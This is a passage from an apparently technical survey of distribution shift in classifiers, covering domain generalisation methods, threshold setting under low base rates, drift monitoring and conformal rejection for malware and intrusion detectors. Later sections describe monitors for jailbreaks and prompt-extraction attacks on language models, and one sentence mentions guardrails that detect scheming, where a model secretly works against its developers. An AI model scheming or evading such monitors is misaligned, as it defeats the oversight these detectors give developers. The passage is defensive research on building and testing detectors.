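Some papers report generalisation across datasets when they have only trained a separate model on each one. In *From Detection to Response*, Islam and Saha (2026) trained one network on CICIDS2018 and another on UNSW-NB15, with different numbers of layers and different ways of balancing the classes. The networks reached accuracies of 99.84% and 95.30% respectively, which the paper's section on "Cross-Dataset Generalization" takes as a sign of strong generalisation. These scores show that a similar design can learn either dataset when it has labels from that dataset, but not how a trained detector would perform on a new network.

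Even the 95.30% may be unreliable. Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a machine with traffic, made up 0.64% of the UNSW-NB15 data, yet the balanced test set contains 38,115 of them. Without copies, that many attacks would require about six million records, but UNSW-NB15 has about 2.5 million. If the researchers made the copies before splitting the data, some test attacks also appeared in training.

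A real cross-source test uses the same trained model, with its weights unchanged, to classify the new dataset. A paper's methods section usually shows whether this was done. Islam and Saha's labels would have been a problem even in such a test. To fit UNSW-NB15 into the three classes they used for CICIDS2018, they grouped software exploits and network scanning with distributed denial-of-service attacks, so the class means different things in the two datasets.

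## Can training make a classifier hold up better on new sources?

Most of the detectors described so far were trained in the ordinary way, by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to this procedure. Many are domain generalisation methods, which compare several labelled training sources to try to find a classifier that will also work on an unseen source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that each method makes its own assumption about what stays the same between sources, and that developers can't test this assumption in advance.

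### Reweighting the examples

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by how much more common such inputs are in the new source:

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

If only the mix of inputs has changed (covariate shift), the expected value of this sum is the error under Q. Estimating the weights requires inputs from the new source but not their labels. In the earlier two-company example, newsletters made up 5% of the mail at the first company and 60% at the second. A newsletter from the first company would get a weight of 0.60/0.05 = 12, and any other message from it a weight of 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42.

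Large weights make training less stable. Among 1,000 messages from the first company, the 50 newsletters would carry 60% of the total weight. The usual rule of thumb for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives the weighted data the value of only about 136 equally weighted messages. If the first company had received no newsletters, reweighting could not make up for their absence. For label shift, the weights are Q(y)/P(y) instead, so the developer needs an estimate of how common attacks are in the new source.

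Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on the worst training source instead of the average loss:

min over f of maxᵢ Rᵢ(f)

where Rᵢ(f) is the average loss on source i. Suppose the three-cue filter from earlier has two training sources of equal size, and the date is right for 95% of messages in the first and 40% in the second. The rule that uses the date scores 96.5% and 82.5%, an average of 89.5%. The rule that uses only the core cues scores 85% in both. ERM picks the first rule for its higher average, while group DRO picks the second because its worst score is higher.

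The error on a mixture of the training sources can't exceed the error on the worst of them, so group DRO limits the error on any new source that is such a mixture. It gives no guarantee for a source unlike all of them. It can also make the classifier worse when one source has many wrong labels, because training then concentrates on errors that it can't usefully fix.

Class balancing within sources gives the two classes equal weight in every source. With k sources, the objective is

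(1/2k) Σᵢ (average loss on malicious examples in source i + average loss on benign examples in source i)

When the classes are balanced within every source, identifying the source does not help a classifier predict the label. In the X-ray experiment by Zech and colleagues, the network whose two training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates scored highest at the outside hospital. Balancing requires both classes in every source, which rules out 11 of the 17 datasets in Fomin's study of malicious prompts. It also does not remove shortcuts within a source, such as the portable X-ray machines that indicated a patient's ward. Because half of the balanced prompts are malicious, the developer has to reset the classification threshold for real traffic.

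### Removing what differs between sources

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the classifier into a part φ that turns an input into features and a part w that turns the features into a prediction. It minimises the total loss over the sources,

Σᵢ Rᵢ(w∘φ), subject to w being the best classifier on the features φ in every source

In the example with two training sources, the best rule when the core cues disagree is to follow the date in the first source and do the opposite in the second. No single w can be best in both if φ includes the date, so IRM has to drop the date. But if the date were right for 95% of messages in both sources, the same w would be best in both and IRM would keep the date. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025), a theoretical paper, lists "sufficient and diverse domains" as the condition under which methods of this kind succeed.

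Adversarial removal of source information, as in domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), trains a second classifier s to guess the source from the features, while φ learns to make it fail:

min over φ and w, max over s, of [average loss(w(φ(x)), y) − c × average loss(s(φ(x)), source)]

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. A related method, CORAL, instead makes the means and covariances of the features match across sources. Both methods aim to reduce d, the distance between sources in the classical error bound. They work if the features that predict the label are distributed alike in every source.

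If the sources contain different shares of each class, the label is correlated with the source. Suppose source A is 80% malicious and source B is 20% malicious. A perfect detector would flag 80% of A and 20% of B, so its predictions would help to identify the source. If the features have the same distribution in both sources, any detector that uses them must flag the same share q in both. Its error rate in each source is at least the difference between q and that source's malicious share, so its average error across the two is at least 30% for any q. If A is entirely malicious and B entirely benign, the average error is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

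Collections of malicious prompts often consist almost entirely of one class, which fits Fomin's finding that removing dataset information lowered accuracy. A variant called C-DANN avoids the problem by matching features separately within each class. With single-class datasets, though, it can match attacks only with other attacks and harmless prompts only with other harmless prompts. The classifier could still use a difference in format between the two groups as a shortcut.

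Removing source information can also go wrong when the classes are balanced. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, studied this on the hospital slides in Camelyon17. They divided the error on new hospitals into four parts:

- error already present on the training hospitals;
- extra error because the features don't separate tumour from healthy tissue at the new hospitals;
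- extra error because no single classifier suits both the old and the new hospitals;
- extra error because such a classifier exists but training didn't find it.

For the models that did well, the second part was the largest. As training made the hospitals harder to tell apart, the features became worse at separating the classes at unseen hospitals. This happened even with ERM, which has no penalty for identifying the hospital.

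The researchers then took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, froze its features and trained only the last layer. The hospital was easy to identify from these features, yet the error on the test hospital was 7.0%, against 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. With the same frozen features, IRM and group DRO had errors of 8.1% and 7.8%. Comparing the frozen network with the one trained from scratch doesn't isolate the effect of keeping hospital information, because the two also differ in pretraining and design. Galstyan and colleagues say that the causal link is unclear. But the result shows that a classifier can work well at a new hospital even when its features can be used to tell which hospital an image came from.

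### Ordinary training in DomainBed

By 2020 there were many domain generalisation methods, each with favourable results on the datasets and settings its developers had chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them under equal conditions. It covered seven image datasets, each with several sources, and nine algorithms, including ERM. For each algorithm and test source, they tried 20 random settings and applied the three selection rules described earlier. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

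| Method | Pooled validation | Held-out training sources | Test source (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Mixup (blends examples from two sources) | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MMD (matches feature distributions) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| MLDG (simulates new sources in training) | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
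| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method beat ERM by as much as a point on average under any selection rule. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, random alterations to the training images and careful tuning. They don't claim to have refuted the earlier papers, since other methods might improve with the same care.

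Some individual datasets show larger differences than the averages do. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST, where the shortcut reverses, against 58.5% for ERM. On the other six datasets, it averaged about 1.8 points less than ERM. With pooled validation, Group DRO scored 33.7% on DomainNet, which has six styles of picture, against 41.2% for ERM, possibly because some styles are much harder than others and training focused mostly on them.

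*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes that ERM has also proved hard to beat on WILDS, a benchmark of more realistic shifts, and in federated learning, where the training data stay with their owners.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, agree that ERM is a good choice but dispute how developers should tune it. They argue that the specialised methods mostly differ in how tightly they restrict a model's complexity, and that a model should be simpler for a new source than for new data from a familiar one. They therefore recommend choosing the strength of the restriction by testing on held-out training sources. Pooled validation did better in DomainBed's results, but much of the difference comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM's average under the two rules differs by only about 0.8 points. Li and colleagues also argue that 20 random settings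 are too few to tune a deep network's complexity accurately.

Some gains have appeared on realistic data since. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used records of about 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents. Their method penalises a model whose predictions are too high on average in some sources and too low in others. With a linear model, it minimises

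Σₑ [Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + (γ − 1) × nₑ × (average error in source e)²]

where nₑ is the number of examples in source e and an error can be positive or negative. At γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. In theory, a larger γ protects against shifts in the same directions as those between the training sources, but larger in size. The researchers also made a version that uses decision trees, which trains on a million observations in about a minute on 32 processor cores.

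When they used the tree version to predict creatinine, a measure of kidney function, a suitable γ lowered the squared error by about 1% at four of the target databases and 3% at a children's hospital in China. For some targets, a model trained only on local data would have needed about twice as many patients to match these small gains. Choosing γ is difficult, because testing on held-out training sources usually gave a value between 1 and 4. That was too low for the targets that differed most from the training sources, where the method could have helped most.

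### Pretraining and weight averaging

Many recent methods start from a network pretrained on a huge dataset and try to preserve what it learned. CLIP, a common starting point, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. It learned to represent each image and its caption as similar lists of numbers, so it can classify an image by finding the class name whose numbers are closest to the image's. Starting from a pretrained network works if pretraining covered inputs like those from the new source.

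Weight averaging addresses a different problem, which is that the final weights of a network depend partly on chance. Instead of keeping the last weights, the developer averages them over many training steps:

θ̄ = (1/T) Σ θₜ

The average works well if all these weights lie in one flat region, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. A shift in the data should then harm performance less too. Averaging leaves a single network, so it needs no extra computation in use. However, it can't remove a shortcut that the network relied on throughout.

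In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) split five of the DomainBed datasets to find out how much the newer methods relied on pretraining. Before any further training, they measured how similar the pretrained model's representation of each image was to its representation of the correct label. They discarded images with a similarity below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often had the label written in the picture. Of the remaining images, they called those above 0.21 "in-pretraining" and the rest "out-of-pretraining". They trained every method on the unsplit sources and scored it separately on each part of the test source.

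| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| Weight averaging (MPA) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 73.6% |
| MIRO (keeps features close to pretrained ones) | 81.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| CLIPood (also keeps weights and outputs close) | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
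| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| Reference model, trained on the test source as well | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

ERM lowered the pretrained model's score on all images from 71.5% to 65.5%. Avoiding this drop accounts for nearly half of CLIPood's 12.6-point lead over ERM. The tuning may also exaggerate the lead, because each method used its developers' recommended settings, and DomainBed showed that a carefully tuned ERM can catch up.

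Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones that carry over. CLIPood closed 68% of the gap between ERM and the reference model on in-pretraining images, but only 35% on out-of-pretraining images. The wildlife photographs in TerraIncognita account for much of the remaining gap. On the out-of-pretraining part of that dataset, CLIPood scored 19.9% and the reference model 83.2%. Without TerraIncognita, CLIPood closed about 97% of the gap on in-pretraining images and 61% on out-of-pretraining images. The methods therefore help on out-of-pretraining images too, but much less reliably. Weight averaging, which needs no information about sources, held up well, gaining six points over ERM on these images. SWAD, a version that uses the training sources to decide when to average, gained only four.

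Earlier gains on DomainBed are therefore a poor guide to how much a method will help on inputs that its pretraining data didn't cover. Yu and colleagues found a similar limit. Retraining only the last layer did about as well as retraining the whole network when the new source was photographs (97.7% against 97.4%), but much worse when it was sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). For a public pretrained model, private network traffic may well be more like the sketches.

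### More sources or more examples

Training data can be improved as well as training methods, and the usual choice is between new sources and more examples from the old ones. Li and colleagues derived a bound that separates the two. For n sources with m examples each, the expected error on a new source exceeds the average training error by at most

2R(mn) + 2R(n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

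with probability at least 1 − 2δ, if the sources are random draws from one population. R measures how easily the type of model can fit random labels, and usually falls as its argument grows. More examples per source shrink only the first and third terms. The last term depends on the number of sources alone, and with five sources and 90% confidence it is about 1.8, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 1,660 sources. As a guarantee the bound is useless here, but it does explain why adding examples stops helping.

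A newer theoretical result is more encouraging about small sources. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, finds that the number of examples needed per source is inversely proportional to the number of sources, so doubling the sources would halve the examples needed from each.

The clearest experiment is on detectors of faked speech. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) kept the amount of data fixed and varied the number of real-speech sources and speech generators it came from. Detectors trained on an eighth of the data from each of eight sources consistently beat detectors trained on all the data from one. The best results came from 16 generators with 2,500 samples each. Using more sources helped the scores separate real from fake speech but sometimes lowered accuracy at a fixed threshold,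 so a detector trained on more varied data may also need a new threshold.

They then combined 12 existing datasets, some far larger than others. Their selection method caps the number of fakes from each pairing of source and generator, and picks real recordings from each source in proportion to its fakes. The table gives the average equal error rate on the eight test sets outside the training data. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags.

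| Training data | Hours of audio | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 datasets, simply pooled | 6,400 | 4.0% |
| At most 100 fakes per pairing | 40 | 4.0% |
| At most 2,500 fakes per pairing | 800 | 3.3% |
| All the data, reweighted towards small pairings | 6,400 | 2.9% |

Training on 40 well-chosen hours worked as well as training on 6,400 pooled hours. The experiment can't separate the effect of the cap from the effect of balancing the classes within sources. However, the error on one test set stayed between 13% and 16% under every version of the method.

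Work on faked images suggests the same thing. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports that its detector's AUC on deepfakes fell by 4.9% after about 14 million deepfake images from one large collection were added to a training set of 2.3 million. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.913 on deepfakes after training on only 25,000 real images from 50 sources and an equal number of artificial fakes made from them. About 5,000 real images were enough to get most of the benefit.

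But adding sources does not always help:

- *REVELIO* (2025) tested models that estimate how demanding a task is for the person doing it. With the amount of data held fixed, training on several sources beat training on one mainly when the one was a driving dataset that transferred badly. It was significantly better than the best single source in only one of eight comparisons. More data from the same sources also did nothing consistent, changing the AUC by 0.004 on average.
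- *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained guardrail models on more varied safety data. This consistently helped them to detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, but did little or some harm on other test sets.
- Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, found that adding a second scanner to a set of chest X-rays led the model to learn a shortcut.
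- *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that more varied pretraining images helped overall, but that some styles added little and a few slightly lowered performance on the test style.

Some claims about the benefits of diverse training data also go further than their evidence. *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) trained detectors of machine-written text on 12,000 examples from two to five language models. As the number of models increased, its method's lead over a standard classifier on text from an unseen model grew from 0.3 to 5.1 points. The paper concludes that diversity matters more than volume, but that experiment kept the volume fixed.

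Adding examples from a new source usually helps more than adding the same number from an old one, especially when the developer has only one or two sources. A new source helps most if it resembles the data the classifier will be used on or breaks the link between a shortcut and the label. A new source that contains mostly one class may create a shortcut instead.

### Labelling a few examples from the new source

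A developer who knows where the classifier will run can also label some data there. Londschien and colleagues tested how much this helps by comparing three models as the number of local patients grew. With very few local patients, the model trained only on outside data did best. With more, adjusting that model to the local data worked better, and with enough local patients, a model trained on them alone did best.

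To adjust a linear model, they minimised

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + α‖β − β_outside‖²

over the local patients, where β_outside holds the weights learned from outside data. A large α keeps the model close to those weights, and a small one lets the local data decide. For decision trees, they kept the structure of each tree and updated only the values it predicts.

A model trained on very little local data can match models trained elsewhere. For predicting creatinine at the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 of the hospital's own patients did as well as outside models trained on about 300,000 patients from six databases. This was an extreme case, because children differ a lot from the mostly adult patients in the other databases. Londschien and colleagues also cite earlier work on the same kind of data by Burger and colleagues, who found that doubling the local data helped about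 as much as quadrupling the outside data.

A small local sample won't always be enough. *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, labelled examples from the new source don't reduce the amount of outside data needed until there are enough of them to learn the task from them alone. Researchers also got mixed results when they updated the intrusion detectors described earlier with local examples. Even when local labels don't improve the model, the developer can use them to set the threshold and check the result.

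### Which methods suit which shift

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods under diversity shift (new features) and correlation shift (familiar features with a new relation to the label). They gave each method a point for every dataset on which it beat ERM by more than the margin of error, and subtracted a point for each one on which it did worse. Three methods scored above zero under diversity shift, but only by small amounts. One of them, MMD, had a lower average accuracy than ERM because it did much worse on the wildlife photographs.

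Under correlation shift, only group DRO and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between sources, beat ERM. Their advantage came entirely from Colored MNIST, where VREx scored 56.3%, group DRO 32.5% and ERM 29.9%, all with settings chosen on the test source. On two datasets of real photographs with correlation shift, neither was clearly better than ERM. Most of the evidence that these methods remove shortcuts therefore comes from data built to contain an obvious shortcut.

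For new styles and formats, broad pretraining is the best-supported choice, combined with weight averaging or a penalty that keeps the network close to its pretrained state. Most of the evidence comes from images, and the benefit shrinks where the pretraining data covers the new styles or formats poorly. For shortcuts that identify the source, balancing the classes within each source has a clear rationale and some support from the X-ray experiment, and it has little downside when every source contains both classes. Removing source information is riskier and has rarely beaten ERM.

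Importance weighting suits a new source that has the same kinds of input in different proportions, as long as the training data contain enough of each kind. If only the share of attacks has changed, adjusting the threshold may be enough. If another company counts unwanted advertising as phishing, none of these methods can reveal that, so somebody there has to label some of its mail.

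## What does a shift do to a detector already in use?

Suppose a company runs a detector on a million inputs a day, and 1 in 1,000 of them is malicious. The detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 95% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.5%. The company then takes on new customers with different traffic, and the TPR falls to 80% while the FPR rises to 4%.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
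| Attacks flagged | 950 | 800 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 200 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 39,960 |
| Alerts in total | 5,945 | 40,760 |
| Precision | 16% | 2% |

Analysts checking 80 alerts a day, the labelling capacity mentioned earlier for malware, would need 74 days to get through one day's alerts from before the shift and about 17 months for one day's alerts from after it.

The precision follows from the base rate π, the share of inputs that really are malicious. A random input is malicious and flagged with probability π × TPR, and benign and flagged with probability (1 − π) × FPR. Precision is the malicious share of everything flagged:

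precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

By Bayes' theorem, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate when attacks are rare. In the example, raising the true positive rate from 95% to 100% would increase precision only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.1% would increase it to 49%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this formula to a small computer network that logs a million records a day, and assumed that about 20 of them come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false. The conclusion holds whenever attacks are this rare.

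### Why the old threshold stops working

A threshold can fail on a new source even when the AUC stays the same. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and malicious scores have the same spread and a mean of 4.22. A threshold of 2.58 then gives the original FPR of 0.5% and detection rate of 95%, and the AUC is 0.999. If every score in a new source is 0.83 higher, the AUC is still 0.999, but the FPR is 4%. Raising the threshold by 0.83 would restore the original rates.

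In the company's case, the TPR fell while the FPR rose, so the detector also became worse at separating attacks from harmless inputs. Under the same normal assumption, the new rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.967. Resetting the threshold to an FPR of 0.5% would bring false alarms back to about 5,000 a day, but the detector would catch only about half the attacks.

In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests, the right threshold varied widely between datasets. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the Llama-3.1-8B probe's false positive rate on entirely harmless datasets ranged from 0.4% on Dolly, a set of written instructions, to 17.4% on the Enron emails. On datasets with both classes, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

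Stricter thresholds made the probe miss more attacks, as in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. When Fomin set the threshold for a false positive rate (FPR) of 3% on the harmless datasets, the probe caught 56% of jailbreaks and 54% of attempts to extract secrets. At an FPR of 0.4%, it caught 20% of jailbreaks and 12% of extraction attempts. That lower rate would still mean about 4,000 false alarms in a million harmless inputs.

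The same problem occurs in medical imaging. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* describes a system tested on scans from several institutions, all using the same vendor's scanners. Thresholds chosen to detect 90% of cases in one dataset detected 74% to 97% across the datasets. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* reports image classifiers that kept their AUC at every site while the balance between missed cases and false alarms varied substantially.

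### Setting a threshold on local traffic

To control false alarms, a company can set the threshold on benign inputs from its own traffic. The obvious method is to score a sample and pick the threshold that flags 0.5% of it. But the sample differs from the rest of the traffic by chance, so the true FPR will exceed 0.5% about half the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrates this failure in simulations and proposes a stricter rule. If r of the n benign scores lie above the threshold, the chance that the true FPR exceeds a limit α is

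Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to r

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The company picks the largest r for which this chance is acceptably small, say 5%. With 10,000 benign inputs and a limit of 0.5%, r is 38, so the threshold should flag 0.38% of the sample and not 0.5%.

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the rule requires a minimum sample size. Even a threshold at the highest benign score does not assure an FPR of at most α unless (1 − α)ⁿ is at most 5%. The table shows this minimum and the much larger sample needed to estimate the FPR to within a fifth of its value, both at 95% confidence.

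| FPR | Minimum sample to set a limit | Sample to estimate the FPR within a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 9,500 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 19,100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 96,000 |

The minimum is a poor choice in practice, because a threshold above every benign score in the sample may miss many attacks.

Analysts only need to label the highest-scoring inputs in the sample. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a random 10,000 inputs contain about ten attacks, so analysts can read the top 50 or so, remove the attacks, and set the threshold at the 39th-highest benign score. If they skip this check, attacks near the top will make the threshold too high.

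These calculations assume independent inputs. An FPR measured on ten thousand copies of one newsletter is a poor estimate of the FPR on other mail, so the sample should cover many senders and at least a full week. Estimating the TPR requires attacks, which a benign sample doesn't contain.

*Automatic correction of performance drift* avoids labels by aligning the scores from a new site with scores from a reference set. This restored the intended balance of errors in two image tasks. In a security detector, however, aligning the scores would keep the share of flagged inputs about the same even if attacks became much more common, so the detector could miss much of the increase.

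### Monitoring without labels

The simplest thing to monitor is the number of alerts. In the company's case, it rises from 5,945 to 40,760 a day, an obvious change. A fall in detection is much harder to see. If the TPR halved to 47.5% and the FPR stayed at 0.5%, the detector would miss 525 attacks a day instead of 50, but the number of alerts would fall by only 8%, which normal daily variation could easily hide.

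Comparing the distribution of scores with last month's has the same weakness, because 999 of every 1,000 scores come from benign inputs. A company can also compare the inputs themselves, for example by training a classifier to tell this month's from last month's. As with the artificial fog described earlier, this can show that something has changed but not whether the change matters. Estimating accuracy from the agreement between models is closer to what the company needs, but it can't detect concept shift.

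Tests of drift monitors can also be too easy. Transcend, an earlier malware monitor, was tested on two merged app collections. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) compared how often features occurred in the training and test malware. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 697 for the merged collections but averaged 190 between successive periods of a single collection, so a monitor that detects the change between collections may miss the smaller change over time.

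### Rejecting doubtful predictions

Barbero and colleagues built a new version, Transcendent, which sets aside predictions that look unreliable. It uses conformal p-values, which rank a new input among known examples of the class that the classifier predicts for it.

1. Split the training data in two. Train the classifier on one part and keep the other for calibration.
2. Give each calibration example a nonconformity score, which is higher for less typical members of a class. For a linear classifier, this can be minus the distance from the decision boundary, so that examples near the boundary score highest.
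3. When a new app arrives, let the classifier predict its class and compute its nonconformity score in the same way.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of calibration examples of that class whose score is at least as high.
5. Accept the prediction if the p-value reaches the threshold for that class. Otherwise set the app aside.

Suppose the classifier labels an app malicious, and only 4 of 200 malicious calibration apps lie at least as close to the boundary. The app's p-value is then 4/200, or 0.02. If the threshold for malware is 0.10, the p-value falls below it and the app goes to an analyst or another check.

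A second version trains ten classifiers, each with a different tenth of the data held back for calibration, and accepts a prediction if most of the ten classifiers accept it. The original Transcend had to train a new classifier for every training example. Barbero and colleagues estimate that this would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data, while the single split took 11.5 hours.

The test of Transcendent used the Drebin classifier, trained on Android apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years. Transcendent's thresholds were chosen to give the best F1 on the calibration apps it accepted, while rejecting fewer than 15% of all calibration apps. The table shows F1 averaged over the 48 months (the AUT introduced earlier).

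| Predictions | Single split | Ten classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| All, with no rejection | 0.440 | 0.483 |
| Accepted | 0.762 | 0.950 |
| Rejected | 0.000 | 0.064 |

Rejecting apps by the classifier's own output probabilities helped much less than using p-values, raising F1 with ten classifiers from 0.455 to 0.532. This is a little surprising, because for one linear classifier both measures should rank apps of the same predicted class by their distance from the boundary. Much of the advantage of p-values may therefore come from better-placed thresholds. Distance from the boundary also reflects how uncertain the classifier is more than how unfamiliar the app is, so a new kind of app that lands far on the wrong side would not be rejected.

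Barbero and colleagues take the F1 score of 0.000 to mean that the classifier would have got every rejected app wrong. F1 does not count harmless apps correctly labelled as such, so the score shows only that the classifier would have caught none of the rejected malware. Kan and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from rejection over four years, so the gain seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

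Volume is a bigger obstacle. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day in this test, well within a capacity of 80, but rejecting 15% of a million daily inputs would mean 150,000 reviews. Barbero and colleagues suggest less laborious responses where possible, such as asking a doubtful account's owner to solve a CAPTCHA. They also recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the classifier needs retraining. In their test, the rate started near its calibrated level and rose each year as the classifier got worse.

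### Does a better classifier notice more?

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested many researchers' assumption that a more accurate classifier is also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They took 56 image networks of the same design, each trained on ImageNet in a different way, and paired each network with each of 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images. They then tried these pairs on eight sets of images from outside ImageNet's classes.

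Detection improved as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard network, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. Most of the networks below 76% had undergone adversarial training, which lowers ID accuracy. Still, the newer training recipes that raised accuracy did not improve detection.

The best method also depended on how the network was trained. The combination of network and method accounted for 21% of the variation in results, more than either did alone. Methods that use only the classifier's confidence often confused difficult familiar images with unfamiliar ones. The most common of these methods had an AUC of 0.91 on familiar images the network classified correctly versus unfamiliar ones, but 0.68 when the familiar images were misclassified. GRAM, which uses statistics from many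 layers of the network, scored 0.90 in both cases.

These experiments tested new kinds of object, not new attacks, so the numbers may not apply to security. But the experiments are a good reason to retest any check for unfamiliar inputs whenever the classifier it relies on changes, even if the new classifier is more accurate.

### Noticing a new source of attacks

A series of prompts can reveal a change that a single prompt can't. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) describes Persist-3, a monitor that looks for attacks made by an unfamiliar method. It uses the protected language model's activations and a calibration set for each known attack method, or source.

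For each new prompt x and known source k, the monitor calculates a distance from the source's typical activations and then a p-value:

pₖ(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far from source k as x) / (nₖ + 1)

where nₖ is the number of calibration prompts for that source. It then averages −log pₖ over the last ten prompts. If the prompts really come from source k, this average is usually near 1, and it is higher if they don't. The monitor takes the lowest average over all the known sources and raises an alarm if it stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

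Taking the lowest average prevents false alarms when an attacker uses a familiar method. Suppose the threshold is 2 and there are two known sources. If the averages are 3.1 and 0.9, the prompts fit the second source, so there is no alarm. If the averages are 3.1 and 2.8, the prompts fit neither source, so there is an alarm.

The researchers left out each of eleven attack methods in turn, using four language models, and replayed streams of 1,000 prompts that switched methods halfway through. Persist-3 detected 46% of switches to an unseen method and raised a false alarm on 0.6% of switches between known ones. SR-DKW, a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 65% and raised a false alarm on 0.3%. The intervals around the detection rates are wide (34–63% and 49–79%) because there were only eleven methods. The farther a method was from the nearest known one, the more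 often the monitor detected it, with a correlation of 0.98.

In another replay, the researchers added the monitors to existing detectors and escalated every prompt after an alarm. With MTK, the detector that compares activations, the share of successful attacks blocked rose from 39.7% to 47.1% with Persist-3 and 49.7% with SR-DKW. With Meta's Prompt Guard 2, it rose from 30.4% to 37.4% with Persist-3 and 40.0% with SR-DKW. Every 100 extra prompts escalated in these streams stopped five to eight more attacks, assuming that escalation always prevents the harmful answer.

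The streams contained only attacks, which makes the problem much easier than it would be on a real service. If 999 of every 1,000 prompts are harmless, ten prompts in a row will rarely include an attack. A company would have to group prompts by account, or pick out suspicious ones, before a monitor like this could help.

### Labels that arrive late and selectively

Analysts mostly investigate what a detector flags, so a company gets few labels for the inputs the detector lets through. In the opening example, the flagged inputs contain 950 attacks per day before the shift and 800 after it. The detector is missing four times as many attacks after the shift, but from those labels alone, attacks appear to have become less common.

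Reviewing a random sample of unflagged inputs would correct this impression, but it takes a lot of work. Before the shift, about 1 in 20,000 unflagged inputs is an attack, so analysts would have to read about 60,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling high-scoring inputs more heavily and weighting the results is more efficient. Suppose the 10,000 unflagged inputs with the highest scores contain 40 of the 50 missed attacks. A random 2,000 of them would include about eight attacks, each counted as five in the estimate. The remaining inputs still need a small random sample, because a completely new attack may get a very low score.

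Labels can also arrive too late to be useful, as with the antivirus verdicts described earlier. The detector itself is the quickest source of provisional labels.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreak detection using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month, and over the next nine months the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They also tested a version retrained every week with its own predictions as labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as one retrained on human labels, while the original caught 95.8%.

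Retraining on its own labels worked less well in other conditions:

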